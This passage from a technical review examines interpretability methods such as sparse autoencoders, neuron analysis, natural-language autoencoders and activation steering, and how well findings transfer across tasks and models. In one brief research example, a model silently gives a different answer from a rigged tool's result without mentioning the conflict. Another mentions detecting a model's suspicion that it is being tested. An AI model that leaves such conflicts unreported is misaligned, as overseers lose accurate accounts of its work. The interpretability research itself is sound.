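This conclusion needs a better control. As they describe the procedure, they replaced the state with the dictionary's reconstruction, minus the chosen features, and compared the result with the untouched model. Reconstruction error could cause most of the damage whether they removed the strongest 50 features or a random 50. About 88% of the features were active less than 0.1% of the time or never, so a random 50 from the whole dictionary would include only about six that were active more often. Removing those would probably do less harm than removing the strongest 50. In a version of the model with a different training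 method, the two losses were 29.64 and 29.63 points, which also suggests a shared cause. Hoang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing reconstructions with and without the feature.

The Sudoku model also differs from a language model in ways that limit the comparison. It receives all 81 cells at once, and its attention runs in both directions. It refines a hidden state over up to 16 rounds without writing a reasoning trace. Rodrigues and Kang suggest that its representations may be more spread out than those of language models, because the same state has to hold the puzzle, the constraints and the developing solution.

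### Neurons as an alternative

Some researchers prefer to study the model's own neurons, the intermediate values inside its feed-forward layers, rather than a trained dictionary. Neurons need no extra training, don't depend on an SAE's random seed, and leave no reconstruction error. But researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this impression was largely wrong. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, counting positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as a single job. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

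A companion study from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then had AI agents describe each neuron they examined. Using the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

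These results are promising, but random text is an easy comparison, and the 73% applies only where the neuron is strongly active. A small increase in average loss could also hide a large effect on a few important tokens, as could a high fraction of variance explained. Tigges and colleagues discuss restoring reasoning with a group of activations they call "double-negative", which suggests that reasoning needs more than the strongest activations. Analyzing neurons also leaves out attention, as analyzing features does.

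*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) examined whether neuron activations at the last token predict a correct solution, using Qwen3 models and problems from AIME and AMC-12, another mathematics contest. Such a prediction could be useful without explaining how the model solved the problem. If the last token mostly shows whether the solution is finished, the prediction could also have the weakness that Nagilla and colleagues found in reward labels.

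### Activations described in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second copy, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

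Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that its descriptions are appealing because anyone can read them, while SAE features have to be interpreted by trained researchers. The descriptions also aren't limited to a fixed dictionary. The method explains 60% to 80% of the variance. The AIRI dictionary's score falls within that range, but the models and activations differ too much for a fair comparison.

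The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked both. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction, which suggests that the information is in their meaning and not in a hidden code. But the descriptions often contained false details about the text the model had read. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred over several tokens.

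One case shows what the method can add to a written trace. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The method's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate analysis of the model's features supported this.

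In another test, the researchers changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. This worked only about half the time, perhaps because the plan is also represented in other layers or at other tokens. The method, like most dictionaries, reads only one layer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have applied the method to transcripts that contain reasoning, including answers to GPQA questions, but they did so to find signs that the model suspected a test, not to study how it solves problems or why it backtracks. In a study of backtracking, a verbalizer that receives an activation from just before "wait" could write, on plausibility alone, that the model doubts its result. The researchers could check claims about the input against the text, but they had no similar record for checking claims about the model's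 thoughts.

### When a partial account is enough

A researcher can explain one behavior without reconstructing everything else. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. Hu and colleagues made responses much shorter by removing a small group of adapter features. Neither result depends on knowing what the remaining neurons or features do.

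Subject-verb agreement is a simple case because the model makes the relevant choice at one token. Backtracking can depend on a result from thousands of tokens earlier, and its effects may continue for thousands more. An account of backtracking would need to predict when it occurs in new traces, and removing the parts the account identifies would have to reduce backtracking more than removing other parts of similar strength.

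An incomplete account is much less useful for showing that something is absent than for showing that it is present. The graphs from Hu and colleagues, for example, couldn't rule out a check that relied on attention. Nor can an incomplete account establish a safety claim that a model has no hidden doubts about its answer, because the doubts could be in the part the method doesn't cover.

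## How far findings carry to other prompts, tasks and models

Suppose a researcher finds a feature for rechecking on competition mathematics and wants to use it on chemistry questions. Three separate things might carry over:

- Reconstruction: the dictionary still reproduces the model's activations well.
- Meaning: the feature is still active when the model rechecks its work, and not otherwise.
- Steering: strengthening the feature still makes the model recheck.

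Reconstruction quality, feature activation and steering effects can transfer separately. A dictionary may reconstruct chemistry text well using its chemistry features while its rechecking feature stays inactive. Steering with the rechecking feature could still work, because steering adds the feature's direction to the model's activations whether or not the feature is active.

Whether a finding carries over also depends on how much the new test differs from the original. The new test may reword the same questions, use a new dataset for the same task, switch to a different task or subject, or use a different model. A feature's index number has no meaning in another model's dictionary, so researchers can transfer either the direction itself, if the models are closely related, or only the procedure for finding features. Ward and colleagues transferred a direction when they steered a distilled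 model with a vector from its base model. Researchers who run one selection rule on six models transfer only the procedure.

### Dictionaries for one subject

A dictionary has a limited number of features, and most of them come to represent whatever is common in its training text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries on medical text alone for two Gemma 2 models, which are not reasoning models. On medical text, these dictionaries explain 15% to 20% more variance than Google's general ones for the same models. They also have features for infectious mononucleosis and taste, while the features that respond to medical text in a general dictionary include one for the word "often" and one for "a" and "an".

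About 94% of the training examples come from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, and all of them share the same layout. Some of the gain may therefore come from fitting exam questions rather than medicine. O'Neill and colleagues report no results for other kinds of medical writing, such as clinical notes, or for text on other subjects.

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, did measure what a dictionary loses elsewhere. They started with a general dictionary for Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary base model. It explains 71.9% of the variance on general educational web text but less on chemistry, Russian text and United Nations debates. They then tried two remedies, retraining the whole dictionary on the new subject and adding a small second dictionary. This table gives the variance explained:

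| Subject | Original, on subject | Retrained, on subject | Retrained, on general text | With second dictionary, on subject | With second dictionary, on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 83.7% | 44.8% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 85.0% | 51.5% | 77.4% | 71.9% |

Retraining gives the best result on the new subject but lowers performance on general text by 20 to 27 points, even though the retrained dictionaries use more features per token (66 to 95 instead of 50).

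The second dictionary leaves the first one unchanged and learns only its leftover error:

e = x − x̂

ê = W'_dec σ(W'_enc x + b'_enc)

x ≈ x̂ + ê

The second dictionary takes the activation x as input and is trained to predict the error e with its output ê. It has 1,024 features, about five of which are active per token on the new subject. It has no decoder offset, so it adds nothing when no feature is active.

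For example, with one active feature, the miniature dictionary from earlier reconstructs (4, 3) as (2.88, 3.84), which leaves an error of (1.12, −0.84). That error is 1.4 × (0.8, −0.6), so a second dictionary with the single direction (0.8, −0.6) can remove it. If its encoder uses the same numbers as weights, the score for (4, 3) is 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.4. The score for (3, 4) is 0, so the second dictionary doesn't change that input's reconstruction, which was already correct.

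But the score for (5, 0) is 4, so the second dictionary would now change the first dictionary's perfect reconstruction of that activation to (8.2, −2.4). Encoder weights of (2.8, 1.4) with an offset of −14 avoid the problem because they give 1.4 for (4, 3) and 0 for the other three activations.

Koriagin and colleagues train the second dictionary only on the new subject, so training doesn't directly penalize it for being active on other text. With fewer than 100 million tokens of training, the second dictionary lowered the variance explained on general text by up to 31%. After about 200 million tokens, the drop was under 1%.

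The same method could adapt general dictionaries such as Gemma Scope 2 or Qwen-Scope to long reasoning traces without retraining them. This would address only reconstruction. Researchers would still need to test what activates the new features and how they affect the model.

### Recognizing questions without an answer

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful test of whether a feature's meaning transfers. They studied answerability, which is whether a question can be answered from what the model has been given or knows, in a Gemma 2 chat model, which is not a reasoning model. They used 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them, to search dictionaries of 131,000 features for ones that separate answerable from unanswerable questions. For each feature, they fitted a simple rule that predicts the label from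 the feature's score at the last token. As a baseline, they trained linear probes on the whole activation.

They then applied both to four other datasets. These are the results for layer 31, the later of the two layers they studied:

| Dataset | Example of an unanswerable question | Best features from SQuAD | Linear probe from SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, new questions | A date that the passage doesn't give | About 80% correct | About 90% correct |
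| IDK | Where an arrest took place, when the text mentions only the arrest | A few match the probe | Similar to the best features |
| BoolQ | A yes-or-no question paired with the wrong passage | Poor | Varies with the training sample |
| Equations | n × t, when the text gives only n and u | Several do well | Does well |
| Celebrities | The age of an invented person | A few do fairly well | Poor |

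Rewording the SQuAD prompt made little difference to either method. Heindrich and colleagues tried five variations, for example calling the passage an "excerpt" or the question an "inquiry". Combining up to five features improved the results on SQuAD, but on the other datasets no combination beat the best single feature. Transfer was generally worse in layer 20, and the equations were no longer easy.

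Probes trained on different samples of SQuAD also varied a lot in accuracy on the other datasets, even though they pointed in similar directions. Small differences in direction may affect accuracy much more on those datasets than on SQuAD.

When Heindrich and colleagues instead searched each dataset separately, they found a feature with over 80% accuracy in each one. Luck can't explain this, because with 600 celebrity questions, the best of 131,000 useless features would reach only about 60%. They conclude that good features exist but the standard search fails to find them.

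That conclusion is plausible but goes a little further than the evidence. A feature for famous names would separate answerable from unanswerable celebrity questions very well, and a feature for a letter that has appeared before would do the same for the equations, but neither would represent answerability in general. The model may have one general feature that the search missed, or several unrelated features that each work on one dataset. One could distinguish these possibilities by looking for a single feature that works on all five datasets.

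The same problem would arise for "uncertainty" or "reflection" in a reasoning model, where a feature chosen using mathematics problems may respond to something that accompanies doubt only in mathematics. In a related result, Ma and colleagues found that the share of token-driven features in a distilled model differed between mathematics problems and general questions.

### Different tasks give different lists

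Feature searches on different tasks return lists that overlap only partly. He et al. repeated their comparison of direct and step-by-step prompts on three tests and listed the top 25 features for each test. They measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear on at least one of them. If two lists of 25 share s features, the index is s / (50 − s).

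| Pair of tests | Jaccard index | Shared features out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | 0.11 | 5 |
| GSM8K and logic puzzles | 0.09 | 4 |
| GPQA Diamond and logic puzzles | 0.28 | 11 |

Two random lists from a dictionary with tens of thousands of features would almost never share any, so chance does not explain the overlap. But more than half of each list depends on the test. All three cases use the same prompts, so some of the shared features may respond to the request to think step by step.

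Tasks that look similar can share even fewer features. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) examined three families of spatial reasoning tasks, involving relations between objects, compass directions and coordinates. Their feature sets overlapped by 12% to 18%. The researchers trained dictionaries on the layer where a probe worked best for each family. Any comparison across separately trained dictionaries could understate the overlap, because training runs can produce different features even from identical data.

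### From grade-school problems to logic and science

The first-step steering by He and colleagues is also the broadest test of whether steering transfers. They searched for features with 1,000 GSM8K training problems, chose the layer, the features and the strength for each model on validation data, and kept those settings for all three tests. The table gives accuracy on direct-answer prompts, before and after steering:

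| Model | GSM8K | Logic puzzles | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% → 73.3% | 50.8% → 61.6% | 28.7% → 28.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% → 88.8% | 94.0% → 93.6% | 41.9% → 44.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% → 60.6% | 39.6% → 66.4% | 26.7% → 24.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% → 60.0% | 83.2% → 88.4% | 32.8% → 27.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% → 74.0% | 59.6% → 65.6% | 30.8% → 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% → 70.9% | 86.4% → 95.6% | 32.3% → 33.3% |

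On GSM8K, where the features came from, every model gains at least 25 points. On the logic puzzles, which ask for the order of three objects, the gains are smaller. The scores are consistent with a test set of 250 puzzles, and at that size only the gains of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma 3 12B exceed two standard errors. Llama 3.3 70B had little room to improve on the puzzles.

On GPQA Diamond, the effect disappears for most models and may reverse for some. Gemma 3 4B loses 9.1 points, or 18 questions, about two standard errors. He et al. suggest that these questions depend less on multi-step reasoning. But the suspected limit of about 512 tokens could also explain the losses, because the two models that lost the most, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, also wrote the longest steered answers, averaging 418 and 353 tokens.

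A smaller experiment with the R1 distillation of Llama supports this explanation, because the model was able to write much longer answers there:

| Test | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Step-by-step prompt | Tokens, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.8% | 74.8% | 77.4% | 651 |
| Logic puzzles | 41.6% | 96.4% | 98.4% | 294 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.3% | 41.4% | 42.9% | 3,742 |

Steering also seems to help on GPQA Diamond when the model has enough room to write, although the gain of 14 questions is only about 1.5 standard errors. A distilled reasoning model already strongly tends to write long traces, so steering may only undo the request for a direct answer. He et al. don't list the features, layer or strength for this model, so it's unclear whether they used the same settings for all three tests.

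The feature probably transfers because it triggers intermediate reasoning steps. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering changed the most likely first token from a number or symbol to "Let". If this explanation is right, steering would help with any task that benefits from intermediate steps, whatever the subject. Consistent with this, the features that He and colleagues chose on GPQA Diamond improved performance on GSM8K and the logic puzzles, but not on GPQA Diamond.

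The steered feature in Llama 3.1 8B also activated on prompts to "think carefully", "solve carefully" or explain the answer, in some cases more strongly than on the original step-by-step prompt. But in a sample of GSM8K answers, its activity correlated only weakly (0.14) with whether the prompt asked for steps, and practically not at all with whether the answer was correct.

The settings differ between models. He and colleagues list one feature for each Llama model, five for each Qwen model and ten for each Gemma model, though they often describe the intervention as steering one feature. The strength, measured relative to each feature's typical size, ranges from 15 to 70. The procedure worked on six models, but applying it to another would require a new search for settings.

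Steering Llama 3.1 8B with random features from the same layer gave an average GSM8K accuracy of 26.1% over ten runs, close to the unsteered score. On GSM8K, this rules out a general effect of disturbing the model, but the control was not repeated on the logic puzzles, where the gains are small enough to need it. In the suppression experiment, the strength was adjusted separately for each dataset, so the drop on logic puzzles doesn't show that one fixed intervention transfers.

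The dictionary features look better when compared with the plain steering vector. He and colleagues applied the vector from GSM8K unchanged to the logic puzzles. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.4 in Qwen3-4B, but did not rise in Gemma 3 4B. Answers stayed as short on average as before in all three models, so the vector did not make the models write steps, whereas the dictionary features did.

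### A math teacher and a quiz contestant

Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, chose features separately for arithmetic and commonsense questions in three non-reasoning models, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. They told the model to act as a mathematics teacher for arithmetic and as a contestant in a general knowledge quiz for commonsense questions. They compared 1,000 questions with and without the role, and scored each feature by how much more strongly and how much more often it was active with the role. They combined the 15 highest-scoring features, weighted by their average strength, into the steering vector.

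The top arithmetic feature promotes words like "math", and the top commonsense feature promotes words like "quiz". The selected features differ between the tasks, but this was almost inevitable because one prompt mentions mathematics and the other a quiz. The two examples also come from different models, Gemma 2 9B for arithmetic and Gemma 2 2B for commonsense. Swapping the roles in the two prompts while keeping the questions the same would show whether the task or the prompt determines the ranking.

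Steering beat the original prompt in 25 of 27 combinations of model, test and number of worked examples, and tied in the other two. Many of these gains were tiny. On GSM8K with four worked examples, Gemma 2 9B went from 66.57% to 66.79%, a difference of three problems out of 1,319. The larger gains came without worked examples. For example, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 31.9% to 39.8% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

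Some of the unsteered scores are suspiciously low. Gemma 2 2B scored 17.2% on CommonsenseQA without worked examples, below the 20% expected from guessing among its five options. Answers were also limited to 150 tokens, so steering may have raised scores partly by helping models finish in time or state a clear answer. Ordinary prompting sometimes worked much better than steering. On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems, steering raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 37.5% to 45.1%, while the best of five role prompts raised it to 75.3%.

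To test how much the highest-ranked features matter, Wang, Shu and colleagues steered with the features ranked 6 to 20 instead of those ranked 1 to 15. In Llama 3.1 8B, this turned a 7.9-point gain on CommonsenseQA into a 1.2-point loss. The gains on arithmetic shrank less. Commonsense steering therefore seems to rely on a few features, while arithmetic steering can use a wider set. They did not try either task's features on the other task, so they did not test whether the features transfer.

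### What Resa's dictionary contributes

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, report transfer between both datasets and models. They improved DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model by training it with a dictionary inside it. Their method, SAE-Tuning, works as follows:

1. They train a dictionary on one layer of a source model as it reads mathematics questions with their final answers but no reasoning.
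2. They freeze the dictionary and insert it into a target model, where its reconstruction replaces the real activation.
3. They train low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights, so that the target's next-token predictions with the dictionary match those without it.
4. They remove the dictionary and keep the adapters.

They argue that step 3 teaches the target model the reasoning features in the dictionary. That isn't obvious from the training objective, which rewards agreement between two sets of predictions rather than correct answers. A model could reach agreement just by becoming less sensitive to reconstruction errors.

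The controls compare average scores on six tests, mostly in mathematics. The reported score is the best of several saved versions from each training run, so the range is also informative:

| Training | Reported average | Range over saved versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | Not applicable |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers | 39.0% | 35.6% to 39.0% |
| SAE-Tuning, generic public dictionary | 45.0% | 42.8% to 45.0% |
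| SAE-Tuning, public dictionary adapted to the source model | 47.3% | 45.7% to 47.3% |
| SAE-Tuning, new dictionary for the source model | 47.4% | 44.2% to 47.4% |

The source model in the last two rows is the same distilled model after further reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning differs from the paper's method in two ways: it doesn't use the dictionary, and its objective is to predict the given text. Either difference could explain its low score, which Wang, Asilis and colleagues take as proof that the dictionary is essential.

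The generic dictionary is a better control, and it gains 3.8 points, compared with 6.1 for the adapted one. The 2.3-point difference is less than one standard error, which is large because half of the tests have only 30 or 40 problems. A dictionary trained from scratch on the untouched model scored 48.1%, as good as any in the table, so the extra reinforcement learning in the source model doesn't seem to matter either.

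The experiment lacks a control with a random dictionary. If inserting random directions with a similar reconstruction error produced the same gain, the gain would not come from the features in the original dictionary.

Another reason for doubt is that SAE-Tuning did about as well on layers without reasoning features as on layers with them. Wang, Asilis and colleagues call a feature a reasoning feature if it is active at both tags around the reasoning trace and nowhere else in the prompt. They repeated SAE-Tuning on 26 layers, and the best result, 49.4%, came from a layer with no such features. The four layers without any averaged 47.4%, and the other 22 averaged 47.1%.

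They argue that the overall patterns still agree, since three clusters of layers fit both the feature counts and the scores, with similar centers. But the similar centers are weak evidence, because the scores differ by only four points across all layers, and three clusters fitted to a nearly flat pattern will spread out evenly.

To test transfer between datasets, they trained the dictionary on the STILL problem collection and ran step 3 on four others. The resulting models averaged 48.6% to 49.5%, about the same as models trained on each collection by reinforcement learning. However, one of the four collections contains all of STILL and the other three share some of its sources, so this only tests transfer between similar datasets. A generic dictionary might have done nearly as well here too.

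In a test of transfer between models, adapters trained on two Qwen models from the same family gave 47.9% and 47.5% when attached to the distilled model without further training. Something useful clearly transfers, but the adapters are weight changes, not features, and they fit only models with the same architecture and size.

The results also provide little evidence about transfer beyond mathematics. One Resa model is listed at 29.41% on GPQA Diamond, but no single run on that test's 198 questions can produce that score. The model's listed score on Minerva, another quantitative test, is 28.79%, which is 57 out of 198. The GPQA Diamond and Minerva columns are probably swapped in the Resa rows. A swap would leave the averages unchanged but make the gains by subject unreliable.

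### Tests on reasoning models and beyond mathematics

Few transfer tests from 2026 use both a reasoning model and a subject other than mathematics. Besides the small experiment by He and colleagues, the main one is by Fang and colleagues, who chose strategy features with AIME problems and tested them outside that domain on GPQA, using Qwen3-8B and the R1 distillation of Llama. Success rates ranged from 41% to 95%, depending on the strategy, model and test. Success again means that the text shows the intended strategy, whether or not the strategy helps.

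The reflection direction that Zhang and colleagues found in a distilled model carried over, in the same sense, from mathematics to science and logic. Cheng and colleagues compared easy and hard problems in a distilled model, but they used only mathematics problems.

Other 2026 tests use steering vectors without a dictionary. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) fitted a vector on mathematics in four small models trained by reinforcement learning. The vector then raised the share of coding problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by 1.5 to 3 points. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), a vector from GSM8K raised MATH-500 accuracy from 36.4% to 38.2% without new tuning, a gain of nine problems, or about 0.6 standard errors.

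*Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors for different types of logical reasoning also improve GSM8K scores. The dictionary features that these vectors strengthened most had related meanings across the types. But the researchers had refined the vectors to complement each other, which may have produced the similarity.

*Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) used one model's activations to correct another with a different architecture, in 20 pairs of models. The average correction rate was about 25% on both GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. However, the ranking of models by how well they responded reversed between the two tests, so a model that is easy to steer on one task may be hard to steer on another. These rates are the best found in a search over layers and steering strengths, so they don't show whether one setting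 transfers.

The next table groups the studies by what they tested and how far from the original setting they tested it. A dash means none of these studies tested that combination.

| Distance | Reconstruction | Meaning | Steering or tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | — | Mostly stable: Heindrich and colleagues; He and colleagues | — |
| New dataset, same task | — | Mixed: Heindrich and colleagues | Works, but the dictionary's role is unclear: Wang, Asilis and colleagues |
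| New task or subject | Falls, but a second dictionary restores much of it: Koriagin and colleagues | Partial overlap: He and colleagues; *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* | Smaller or absent gains in accuracy: He and colleagues. Strategies carry over: Fang and colleagues |
| New model | — | Few matches between base and distilled model: Galichin and colleagues | A direction from the base model works in the distilled one: Ward and colleagues |

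No study in the table uses a full reasoning model. The only steering evidence for R1 itself comes from Goodfire's examples, where the effect depended on starting to steer after the opening phrase. Whether findings carry over between languages is also an open question. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) proposes using features from languages with plenty of training text to improve reasoning in languages with little.

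### A sound transfer test

A good test would use one task, such as MATH training problems, to choose the features, the layer, the steering strength and when to start steering. The researchers would then fix these choices, along with the prompt, the scoring method and a length limit high enough for the model to finish. They would run this setup unchanged on reworded problems, another mathematics dataset, science questions and logic puzzles. Galichin and colleagues came fairly close to this when they steered ReasonScore features on three benchmarks, but they had used one of the three to pick the features.

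If researchers try 100 candidate features and keep the best, they should also try 100 random features of similar strength and frequency on the first task and keep the best of those. Comparing a selected feature with an average random one gives the selected feature an unfair advantage.

It would also help to choose features directly on each new task, because this shows how much steering could achieve there. One can then calculate the share of the effect that transfers:

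share = (A_transferred − A_random) / (A_native − A_random)

Here A is accuracy on the new task when steering with features from the first task, random features, or features chosen on the new task. If these accuracies are 62%, 52% and 72%, the share is (62 − 52) / (72 − 52), or one half. If features chosen on the new task barely beat random ones, the share is meaningless, and the conclusion should be that steering doesn't help on that task.

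The tests need enough questions to detect a change in accuracy. When accuracy is near 50%, detecting a 5-point gain 80% of the time takes about 1,600 questions if we treat the two runs as independent. Comparing the two runs question by question reduces that number, but a year's 30 AIME problems will rarely be enough, and GPQA Diamond's 198 questions are enough to detect only large effects.

To test whether a feature's meaning transfers, researchers would record when the feature is active in unsteered traces on each task and check whether the model is then doing what the feature's label describes. Accuracy alone can't show this. Suppose a backtracking feature is active before real changes of approach in mathematics but at every "however" in a biology answer. Its meaning hasn't transferred, even if steering with it still works.

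Finally, the test should include prompting, which needs no access to the model's activations. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), Gemma 2 9B, a non-reasoning model, scored 52.2% on GSM8K when steered with the best single feature and 69.7% when given a prompt with eight worked examples. The step-by-step prompt used by He and colleagues also beat steering on GSM8K in five of six models. A feature can still help explain a model when a prompt works better, but researchers who claim that steering improves reasoning on new tasks should show a gain over a good prompt that they also chose in advance.
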